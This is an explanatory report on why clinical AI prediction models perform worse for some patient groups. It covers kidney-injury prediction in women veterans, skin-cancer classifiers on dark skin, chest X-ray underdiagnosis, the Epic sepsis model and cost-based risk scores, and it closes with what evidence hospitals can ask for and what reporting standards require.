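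Suleyman and King called the work their team's "biggest healthcare research breakthrough to date". In the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs' announcement, Secretary Robert Wilkie said such studies could help "people throughout the nation". Neither announcement mentioned that about 94% of the patients were men. Tomašev and colleagues did disclose in their paper that women made up 6.38% of the patients and that "model performance was lower for this demographic", a statement quoted in Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women*.

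Cao reports that the model predicted 56.0% of the men's episodes of kidney injury but 44.8% of the women's. The women's poorer result lowered the overall figure by only 0.2 points, to 55.8%, which implies that women had about 2% of all the episodes.

The model could have a lower sensitivity for women even if it ranked them by risk as accurately as it ranked men. Women at the VA develop kidney injury less often than men, so even a well-calibrated model should give them lower risks on average, and a single cut-off would miss a larger share of their injuries. Researchers needed the AUROC for each sex to find out whether the ranking was worse for women.

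### Rebuilding the model

*Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used an approximation of a simpler model from DeepMind's 2019 paper, because DeepMind's main model isn't public and the VA's computers lacked the hardware to train a similar neural network efficiently. The simpler model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. DeepMind's version had an AUROC of 0.889.

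The reconstruction used 278,813 hospitalisations at 118 VA hospitals, one for each veteran. It had 1,467 inputs compared with DeepMind's 3,599, and no billing codes, which had been important to the original. Its AUROC for any kidney injury was 0.820 on veterans kept out of training. The researchers also had records of 165,359 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, half of them of women, and used 60% of these as a test set. Cao, whose thesis includes the study, gives the AUROC for each sex:

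| Outcome within 48 hours | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kidney injury | 0.794 | 0.819 | 0.848 | 0.844 |
| Stage 2 or worse | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.650 | 0.662 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Dialysis | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.955 |

The large gaps between men and women were in predicting injury of stage 3 or worse, at both the VA and Michigan, and in predicting dialysis at the VA. Fierce Biotech wrote that the model did worse for women "across all levels" of severity. That is too strong, because at Michigan the model ranked women's risk of any injury as well as men's. *Google's kidney damage AI yields inferior results in women* (Fischer, 2022) reported that the model "was accurate in 84% of men, versus 71% of women" at stage 3, but those figures are AUROCs, not the percentage of patients the model gets right.

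The overall result at Michigan could also have misled a hospital. The AUROC for any kidney injury was higher there than at the VA (0.847 compared with 0.820), so reporting only that figure would have made the external validation look like a success. It would have left out the gap for women at stage 3 and the fall in AUROC from 0.774 to 0.655 for everyone at stage 2 or worse.

The stage 3 gap is based on many cases at Michigan but very few at the VA. Only 94 women in the VA data set developed stage 3 injury or worse, so the test set, a random fifth of the patients, probably had about 19 of them. The model made a new prediction every six hours, so these women produced 88 positive cases. Cao gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.652 to 0.770 for the women's AUROC. This assumes the predictions were independent, although several came from the same woman. If the 88 cases carried only as much information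 as 19 separate patients, the interval would run from roughly 0.58 to 0.84 and just reach the men's result. The VA gap is probably real, given the similar finding at Michigan, but its size is very uncertain.

Calibration was also worse for women. Cao measured the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies across ten groups of predictions. For any kidney injury at the VA, that distance was 0.43 percentage points for women and 0.21 for men. Kidney injury followed 2.0% of the predictions for women and 3.6% of those for men, so the error was about a fifth of the women's actual risk and 6% of the men's. The model tended to set women's risk too high, which would lead to unnecessary alarms. At Michigan it overestimated risk for both sexes, and slightly more for women (0.67 points compared with 0.64).

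According to Fischer, Google researcher Alan Karthikesalingam objected that the Michigan team had assessed the weaker of DeepMind's two models. The objection is fair. D'Amour and colleagues found that even versions of the kidney model retrained on the same records could make different decisions when the data changed, so a reconstruction with fewer patients, fewer inputs and a different method may perform differently for women than the original. But by DeepMind's own account, the original also did worse for women, so the objection only makes the size of the problem uncertain.

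### Ten more trees

The Michigan team then tried to repair the model. They kept its 160 rounds of trees and trained ten more on about 33,000 of the Michigan hospitalisations that they had set aside, half of them of women. The AUROCs for stage 3 or worse changed as follows:

| Test patients | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan women | 0.763 | 0.855 |
| Michigan men | 0.827 | 0.886 |
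| VA women | 0.711 | 0.691 |
| VA men | 0.839 | 0.828 |

At Michigan, the update cut the gap between the sexes by about half and improved the results for both. The overall AUROC for stage 2 or worse rose from 0.655 to 0.818, but the AUROC for dialysis fell slightly, from 0.956 to 0.935. University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* quotes Cao as recommending this kind of update to hospitals that want to use a large existing model without building their own.

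After the update, the gap among veterans grew from 0.128 to 0.138. Cao describes this as a worsening, but there were so few severe cases among the women that a change of 0.01 could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that data from thousands of Michigan women brought no visible benefit to women at the VA.

### Was the shortage of women to blame?

This lack of benefit is the main reason the researchers doubted that the small number of women explained the whole gap. If the only problem had been too few women in the training data, they argued, adding women from Michigan should have improved the model's predictions for women everywhere.

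The researchers also checked whether differences between the patients explained the model's worse performance on women veterans. Compared with women veterans, women at Michigan were younger on average (55 compared with 58), more often White (81% compared with 59%) and much more likely to have heart failure (23% compared with 7%). The researchers drew a sample of Michigan women that matched the women veterans in average age and in the shares who were White, had serious kidney disease or had heart failure. The updated model's AUROC for stage 3 or worse was 0.856 in this sample, almost the same as for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for women veterans. Those four characteristics therefore don't seem to explain the model's worse performance on women veterans.

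Cao thinks differences in how the VA treats women are a more likely cause. For example, VA doctors might order fewer blood tests for women, which would leave some of their injuries out of the records. The study didn't examine any such practice, so this is a guess. The reconstruction's AUROC for any injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals, which also suggests that local conditions matter, although some of that spread must be due to small numbers of patients.

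The argument that a shortage of women in the training data did not cause the model's worse performance on women is weaker than it first appears, because women from Michigan can make up for missing women veterans only if the signs of kidney injury mean the same thing in both health systems. The model also improved for Michigan men, which suggests that the ten new trees mostly adapted it to Michigan patients. The researchers did not try updating the model with Michigan men alone, which would have shown how much of the improvement for women came from including women in the data.

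A shortage of women *veterans* therefore remains a possible explanation. The reconstruction's training set had 10,083 women, but only about 60 of them would have developed stage 3 injury. DeepMind's full data set had about 45,000 women, nearly three times as many as the 15,759 in all of the reconstruction's VA data. Training the same trees on the larger set and testing them on women veterans would check this much more directly.

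By contrast, Cao found no clear differences in performance between racial groups and suggested that this may be because about 20% of the veterans were Black. This fits the idea that a model performs better on groups that are well represented in its training data, but doesn't prove it, because race and sex may affect the signs of kidney injury in different ways.

The way doctors define kidney injury may also contribute. According to Demirjian (2024), early research identified being female as a risk factor, but studies using the current definition found it protective. That definition includes a fixed rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL, which is a 50% increase for someone whose usual level is 0.6 mg/dL but 30% for someone at 1.0. Women tend to have lower creatinine, so the same label can reflect a different change in their kidneys. Adding more women to the training set would not make the label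 fit them better.

### An intensive-care study without the gap

Lyu, Fan and colleagues (2024) tested the transfer between sexes more directly in *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction*. They trained models only on men or only on women in Swiss intensive care, then tested each model on the other sex. They used two kinds of model, one with the same design as DeepMind's neural network and one based on decision trees. After correcting for how common kidney injury was in each sex, they found no problem with the transfer for either kind.

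The correction was necessary because Lyu and colleagues scored the models partly by *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, which depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a model catches 80% of injuries and raises false alarms for 20% of patients without an injury. Among 100 men, 50 of whom develop an injury, it raises 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 80%. Among 100 women, 25 of whom develop an injury, it raises 20 correct alarms and 15 false ones, so its precision is only 57%, even though it tells sick from healthy equally well in both groups. Dividing the women's false alarms by three leaves 5, the number expected if injury were as common in women as in men, and brings the precision back to 80%.

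The corrected figure is the right one for judging whether a model has learned something that holds for both sexes. But a nurse deciding how seriously to take an alarm for a woman needs the uncorrected figure, because 15 of the 35 alarms are false.

The same correction would not remove the gap Cao found, because AUROC does not depend on how common a condition is. But the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lyu and colleagues predicted injury of any stage, and the reconstruction's gap for that outcome was only 0.025 at the VA and absent at Michigan. They did not report a separate transfer test for stage 3, where Cao found the serious problem.

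The patients and the labels differed too. Intensive-care staff measure urine constantly, so Lyu and colleagues could count low urine output as a sign of injury, as the full international definition requires. This roughly tripled the number of patients counted as injured. Their models needed only 28 variables and lost little performance even with a training set of about 40 patients. They may have relied on simple signals that work the same way in men and women. A model that must find rare, severe injuries on ordinary wards, where doctors order tests less regularly, may depend more on which patients' records it was trained on.

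### Tests since 2025

The reported performance of newer kidney-injury models is still high. Physician's Weekly describes a 2025 model, developed from the records of 59,936 hospitalised adults, that had an AUROC of 0.93 in its validation cohort. These models often perform worse at other hospitals, even if their training sets included plenty of women.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, developed several models at a South Korean hospital where 53% of the patients were women. For predictions 48 hours ahead, the model that did best in the external tests had an AUROC of 0.907 at that hospital, 0.822 at a second Korean hospital and 0.900 in US intensive-care records. A model made of decision trees, like the Michigan team's, scored 0.885, 0.806 and 0.668 on the same three sets of patients. The main results compare hospitals rather than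 sexes, so they can't show whether the balanced training set protected women, but they do show that a model trained on similar numbers of men and women can still perform worse at other hospitals.

Lee and colleagues also simulated continuous use. The model with the highest AUROC at the first hospital, 0.961, was impractical because, with a cut-off of 0.5, it raised alarms for more than 98% of the patients who did not develop an injury.

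Differences in risk factors between populations may explain such losses. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury*, gave this reason for a model's poorer results at new sites after testing it in six US health systems. Other external results have been better. Madami and colleagues cite a test on 16,760 intensive-care patients in the United States, the Netherlands and Italy, in which a model predicted stage 2 or 3 injury with an AUROC of 0.884.

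None of this shows whether the warnings help patients. The VA planned a trial of the DeepMind model in Palo Alto, but according to Fischer, the trial's status was unclear by December 2022. Cao wrote in 2024 that the VA had not put the model into use, and the review by Madami and colleagues lists no prospective trial of it.

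## In what other ways do clinical prediction models fail for particular groups of patients?

A model can fail a group of patients because the training set had few people like them, because one cut-off doesn't suit everyone, because nobody recorded which patients belonged to the group, because a new hospital differs from the earlier ones, or because the model predicts the wrong outcome. In the best-known example of each, the headline performance did not reveal the problem. A table of the training patients' sex, age and race or skin tone would have given fair warning only of the failure on skin cancer in dark skin. It would also have caused some needless worry, because several of the gaps people feared did not appear. The kidney-injury model for veterans, which did worse for the group that was scarce in its data, is therefore a poor guide to spotting most of these failures in advance.

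### Skin cancer on dark skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, tested three models that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They used 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result, and sorted the patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest skin) to type VI (darkest). They matched patients with dark skin (types V and VI) to patients with light skin (types I and II) who had similar lesions and were of similar age and the same sex where possible. The AUROCs were as follows:

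| Model | Original test | All 656 photographs | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

With cut-offs based on the original data, ModelDerm flagged 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% of those on dark skin. DeepDerm flagged 69% and 23%, respectively. HAM10000 classified most lesions as benign whatever the patient's skin tone, so it missed most of the cancers in both groups.

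Skin tone explains only part of the fall from the original scores, since even on light skin no model scored above 0.72. Doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the benign lesions in this collection were unusually hard to tell from cancers. The collection also included uncommon diseases, and excluding them raised the three AUROCs to between 0.64 and 0.74. HAM10000 was at a further disadvantage because it had been trained only on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, while most of the Stanford pictures came from smartphones.

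The AUROC gaps between light and dark skin are also less certain than the table suggests. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), gives confidence intervals that overlap for light and dark skin in all three models. A rough calculation suggests that only the gap for HAM10000 is too large to attribute to chance. The differences between light and dark skin in the share of cancers that ModelDerm and DeepDerm flagged are much harder to attribute to chance.

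The make-up of the training data gave good reason to expect worse performance on dark skin. DeepDerm and HAM10000 had learned mostly from White patients, and when the researchers trained them further on the new photographs, their AUROCs on dark skin rose to 0.74 and 0.77, slightly above those on light skin. ModelDerm had learned from White and Asian patients, and for common diseases it did about as well on dark skin (AUROC 0.70) as on light skin (0.68). That result is only suggestive, because the interval for dark skin was wide (0.57 to 0.82) and Asian patients are not a substitute for patients with the darkest skin.

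Adding more photographs of dark skin won't help much if their labels are wrong. Three dermatologists judged the Stanford photographs by eye, and by majority vote they identified 72% of the cancers on light skin but 59% of those on dark skin. Many developers use such judgements as labels, so their models may learn to miss the same cancers.

More recent work confirms that the problem persists but suggests skin tone may not be the largest part of it. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a 2025 review of 18 studies, found a pooled AUROC of about 0.88. Accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin, and also fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the best entry in a 2019 contest fell from 82.0% to 58.8% on images that better reflected the variety doctors see. It did especially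 poorly on diagnoses missing from the training set.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar skin from that of unfamiliar diseases. They took a model trained on skin cancers, kept what it had learned about images, and trained only a simple final step for each new task. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers across categories. It was 0.62 on cancer images like those in the training set but 0.21 on photographs that mostly showed other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Random guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14. On Daneshjou's photographs, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.14, and the model did worst on the lightest skin.

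These results are good evidence that missing diseases matter, but weak evidence that skin tone doesn't. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so a gap of about 0.11 between the best and worst of the three groups would be normal even if the model worked equally well for all of them. The two tasks also had different numbers of categories, so the drop of 0.41 can't be compared directly with the gap of 0.14. Still, a clinic that treats mostly eczema should ask which diseases were in the training set as well as which skin tones.

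### Missed disease on chest X-rays

In the second case, the groups with the worst results were not always the rare ones. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on each of three large US collections of chest X-rays and on all three combined (707,626 images). Average AUROCs ranged from 0.805 to 0.859, at or near the best results of the time. They applied the same cut-off to all patients and measured the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled as having no finding.

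In a Boston hospital's collection, which had the most information about patients, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates instead. The figure for the over-80s is unreliable because only 37 test images from that group had no finding.

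A group's share of the training images would have been a poor guide to how often the model missed disease in that group. Women supplied 48% of the Boston images and still had a higher rate of missed disease than men. Asian patients supplied 3% of the images with a recorded race, and people over 80 supplied 7% of all the images, but the study does not list either group among those with higher rates in the Boston data.

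Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms. They see this as a sign that the models systematically err towards classifying these patients as healthy, since a model that was just less accurate for them would make more errors of both kinds. They suspect that the models learned this from doctors, who underdiagnose some of the same groups. The labels came from software that reads radiology reports, and nobody had checked whether that software works equally well for all patients.

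A difference in how common disease is could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 older patients and 100 of 1,000 younger ones have a disease, and that the model behaves as follows:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients called healthy | 60 of 600 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Healthy patients called sick | 100 of 400 (25%) | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| Share of all-clears that are wrong | 60 of 360 (17%) | 30 of 885 (3%) |

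The model is three times as likely to miss disease in a sick younger patient as in a sick older one, but when it calls a patient healthy, it is much more likely to be right if the patient is younger. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report a similar reversal. Among patients their models called healthy, women were less likely to be ill than men, and younger people less likely than older ones. They argue that unequal underdiagnosis is still harmful if a hospital uses the model to decide whom a doctor sees first, because sick patients in some groups would wait longer. That seems right, although the remedy may be a different cut-off rather than more training data.

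Newer models that learn from images and text together have the same problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested one on the Boston collection. The underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Each group had more than 25,000 entries, so chance can't explain the difference, and an audit that compared only men with women would have missed it. Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar problem for racial groups when the same cut-off was used for every group.

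### Subtypes that nobody labelled

An audit can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to each. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied *hidden stratification*, in which a single label covers several kinds of case and a model does badly on one of them.

In one example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from the NIH collection had an AUROC of 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes found that many of the missed cases were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set for a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

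The model had apparently learned to recognise the treatment as well as the disease. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the shortcut usually worked. But those patients were already receiving care, and an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The model therefore did worst for the patients who most needed a diagnosis. (A collapse that doctors have left undrained may also be smaller and harder to see, so the drains may not account for the entire difference.)

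Patients' sex, age and race would not have predicted this failure. If a larger share of men than women in the NIH collection had drains, that could have contributed to the gap between the sexes that Weng and colleagues found there, but neither study tested this.

A second model, which detects hip fractures, performed worse on a rare subtype than its near-perfect overall score would suggest. Its AUROC was 0.994 and it caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but it caught only 91.1% of those classed as cervical, which made up 13% of the total. It missed about seven of the 81 cervical fractures, more than half of its total of about 12 misses. It also caught only 90% of the fractures that a radiologist described as subtle, although there were just 38 of these.

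Finding such groups takes a lot of work. Experts can label subtypes in advance, but only those they think of. They can also study a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a third method, in which a computer clusters cases that the model represents similarly and then compares the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of patients in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. On a collection of bone X-rays, the clusters did not separate the subtypes well.

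*Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for finding groups of patients for whom a model fails when patient information is missing, and notes that the important failures don't always follow the categories available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) identifies a weakness in clustering. Training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant features of an image, such as small differences in how a machine produced it. The network's internal representation may then contain little information about those features, even if they still cause errors.

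### A sepsis model in a new hospital

A model can also fail for all the patients of one hospital. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical-records software, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations at the university's medical centre, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

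Much of the difference came from how each test defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such a test by detecting that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

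The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, which range from slightly worse than guessing to good. Knowing how Epic defined sepsis, and how ill the patients in its tests were, would have been more useful to the Michigan hospital than a breakdown of the training patients by sex and race, which would not have revealed the problem.

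### An updated model without the feared gaps

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits.

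The researchers also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in a group, but they saw no major departure from that pattern to suggest that any of these traits affected how well the model worked. There is a good deal of evidence for this in Black patients, who had 1,824 cases of sepsis across the four systems. Asian patients had only 198 cases, with no more than 68 in any one system, so the study could have missed a moderate gap in performance.

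The definition of sepsis limits this reassurance. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so the audit can't show whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in some groups than in others. The definition may also have favoured the new version over the old one, because the new version was trained on the same international definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

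The hospital still made more difference than the patient's sex or race. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 on the model's 0-to-100 scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cut-off. The analysis also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. The model can't make reliable predictions for such patients, so its AUROC doesn't measure how well it works for them.

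As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Better data on the right patients might have helped in the failures so far, but would not have helped in the one that *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes. Many US health systems use commercial models to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The researchers examined one such model at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically.

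At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. In a simulation, the researchers replaced the healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients may have had more trouble getting to appointments, for example, or doctors may have treated them differently. A model that predicts costs correctly will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

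Even separate results for each race would have looked reassuring, because the model's cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, actual costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise notes that cost would have passed standard validation as a reliable measure. To find the problem, someone had to compare the scores with patients' health rather than their costs.

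Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's own patients and tested them on the rest. The training set was thus about as representative as a training set can be. The models differed only in what they predicted:

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
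|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, such as emergency visits | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted total costs selected few Black patients, even though it was trained on the population it would serve. Predicting a different outcome nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, with only a modest change in how well the models identified expensive or sick patients.

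Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they could enrol patients with lower scores after looking at their records. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. This fits the experiments in which clinicians followed biased advice, although here other factors, such as where a patient lived, also affected who enrolled.

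The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a new outcome that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

Faulty measurements of a model's inputs can cause similar problems. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and differ in accuracy between racial groups. If a model learns from these readings, recruiting more patients with dark skin only adds readings with the same error.

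Data from a wide range of patients can still help developers find a badly chosen outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) revisited the health-cost example with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, only 3% of the available data. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible outcomes, and reports that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased one.

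## What information lets a user judge whether a model will work for a given patient?

The most useful information is the model's measured performance on people like the patient, from a test set that resembles the local population, with an uncertainty interval. The next most useful items are, in order, the number of such people in the test, any test at other hospitals or the user's own, and the make-up of the training set. Reporting standards now call for most of this information, but the public summaries of many authorised medical devices omit it. Better information doesn't guarantee that people will use a model more wisely.

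### What to ask for first

Suppose the staff of the hospital where half the patients are women ask the company how the model did on women. A good answer would be that the test included 2,460 women, 246 of whom had the condition, and that the model flagged 201 of those 246. Its sensitivity for women was therefore 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 86%. The company should also report the number of false alarms, say 221 among the 2,214 women without the condition. A doctor could then work out that a woman the model flags has a 48% chance of having the condition (201 out of 422).

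If the condition affects 5% of the hospital's women instead of 10%, that chance drops to about 30%, which is one reason to prefer a test set that resembles the local population.

The number of patients comes second because a percentage means little without it. A sensitivity of 82% could come from 201 of 246 women or from 9 of 11, and the 95% confidence interval for 9 of 11 runs from 52% to 95%.

A good result at another hospital is evidence that the model doesn't depend on quirks of the hospital that supplied its training data. This evidence ranks third because an external test set can have as few women as the original one. A local test is better still. Before the model influences anyone's treatment, staff can run it on the records of their own past patients, whose outcomes they already know.

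The make-up of the training set is most useful for deciding what else to ask. If the set is 94% male, the user has reason to insist on results for women. Once a sound test has provided those results, the user learns little more from the percentage. But a table of the training patients would not have shown that the health-cost model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The staff should therefore also ask which outcome the model predicts, and whether doctors recorded that outcome equally well for everyone.

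Even a complete answer describes a group, and every patient belongs to many. For an 85-year-old woman with diabetes, the ideal result would come from women over 80 with diabetes. If a tenth of the 2,460 women were over 80 and a fifth of those had diabetes, the test included about 49, five of them with the condition. A narrower group resembles the patient more closely but gives a less certain result. A doctor usually has to settle for broader groups, such as all women and all patients over 80, and be more cautious if the model did badly in any of them.

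### How many patients from a small group are enough?

To estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, researchers need roughly this many patients with the condition:

1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) / 0.05²

Here *s* is the sensitivity they expect, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. The table applies the formula to women, assuming that 10% of women have the condition and 6% of the test patients are women.

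| Expected sensitivity | Women with the condition | Women in the test | All test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 3,850 | about 64,000 |
| 70% | 323 | 3,230 | about 54,000 |
| 80% | 246 | 2,460 | 41,000 |
| 90% | 139 | 1,390 | about 23,000 |

The company's test set of 1,000 patients includes 60 women, six of whom are cases. It would have to be 41 times as large to measure a sensitivity of 80% among women this precisely.

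Severe kidney injury is much rarer than the condition in this example. Of the 15,759 women in the veterans' records that Cao's team used, only 94 (0.6%) developed stage 3 injury. Researchers who did not know what sensitivity to expect would assume 50%, which requires the most cases, and would need 385 women with stage 3 injury. To find that many, they would have to test the model on about 64,500 women, which would mean collecting the records of more than 1.1 million veterans. The actual test set had about 19 women with stage 3 injury, which would give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points in either direction. Using all 94 would reduce it to about 10.

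Researchers can avoid needing such large samples by sampling women with and without the condition separately. Sensitivity depends only on people with the condition, so they could search many hospitals' records for 246 women who had it. They would have to include all such women or a random selection of them, because severe or well-documented cases may be easier to predict. They would also need women without the condition to measure false alarms, but a few hundred would be plenty.

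A hospital could also accept less precision. Doubling the margin of error to ten percentage points cuts the number of cases needed to a quarter, so 62 women with the condition would be enough if the expected sensitivity is 80%. A test of that size couldn't distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from one of 75%, but it would detect a model that misses half of the women's cases.

Finding a gap in sensitivity between men and women can require more cases. With 246 cases among women and thousands among men, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 80% sensitivity for men and 72% for women. They would miss most smaller gaps. A company's claim of "no significant difference between the sexes" is therefore weak reassurance unless the company also states how many women had the condition.

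### What reporting standards call for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a clinical prediction model, several of which cover what a hospital needs to know. Researchers should describe how representative their training and test data are, identify differences between the two, and justify the number of patients in each. They should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and state whether they assessed the outcome consistently across sociodemographic groups. The glossary sets a stricter standard for test data, which "should be representative" of the people on whom the model will be used, than for training data, which are "ideally representative".

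A paper can follow this guidance and still mislead someone who reads only the abstract. The separate checklist for abstracts includes performance figures with intervals, but not subgroup results or any comment on representativeness. A doctor could therefore miss a poor result for women that appears in the full paper. Following the guidance also does not show that a model is good, since researchers can comply while openly reporting that their model misses most of the women's cases. Collins and colleagues state that the guidance is not a tool for judging quality.

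*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides such a tool. It has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The question of whether the choice of participants produced a representative data set appears in both parts. A "no" for the training set lowers the rating of the model's development, while a "no" for the test set indicates a risk of bias, meaning that the performance figure may be systematically too high or too low for the target population.

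Assessors also rate *applicability*, which is how well the study matches the use they have in mind. A test on veterans might measure a model's performance in veterans' hospitals with a low risk of bias, but raise serious concerns about applicability at a hospital where half the patients are women. Moons and colleagues suggest that health professionals make these checks before buying or using a model.

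None of the tool's 34 questions explicitly mentions results for subgroups, although Moons and colleagues say that it addresses fairness throughout. An assessor who follows the wording closely could check the test set, sample size and calibration without noticing that nobody had reported how the model did on women.

Researchers can describe who was in a data set only if the people who assembled it kept a record. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations to address this from the STANDING Together project, to which more than 350 people contributed. Eighteen are for people who assemble health data, and eleven are for those who use the data to build or test AI. Alderman and colleagues want developers to test how their choices affect performance across groups, especially groups with worse health.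 A group can be defined by a combination of traits, such as age and gender.

They also want readers to treat missing information about a data set as a limitation, which respondents in the survey about rashes may have done.

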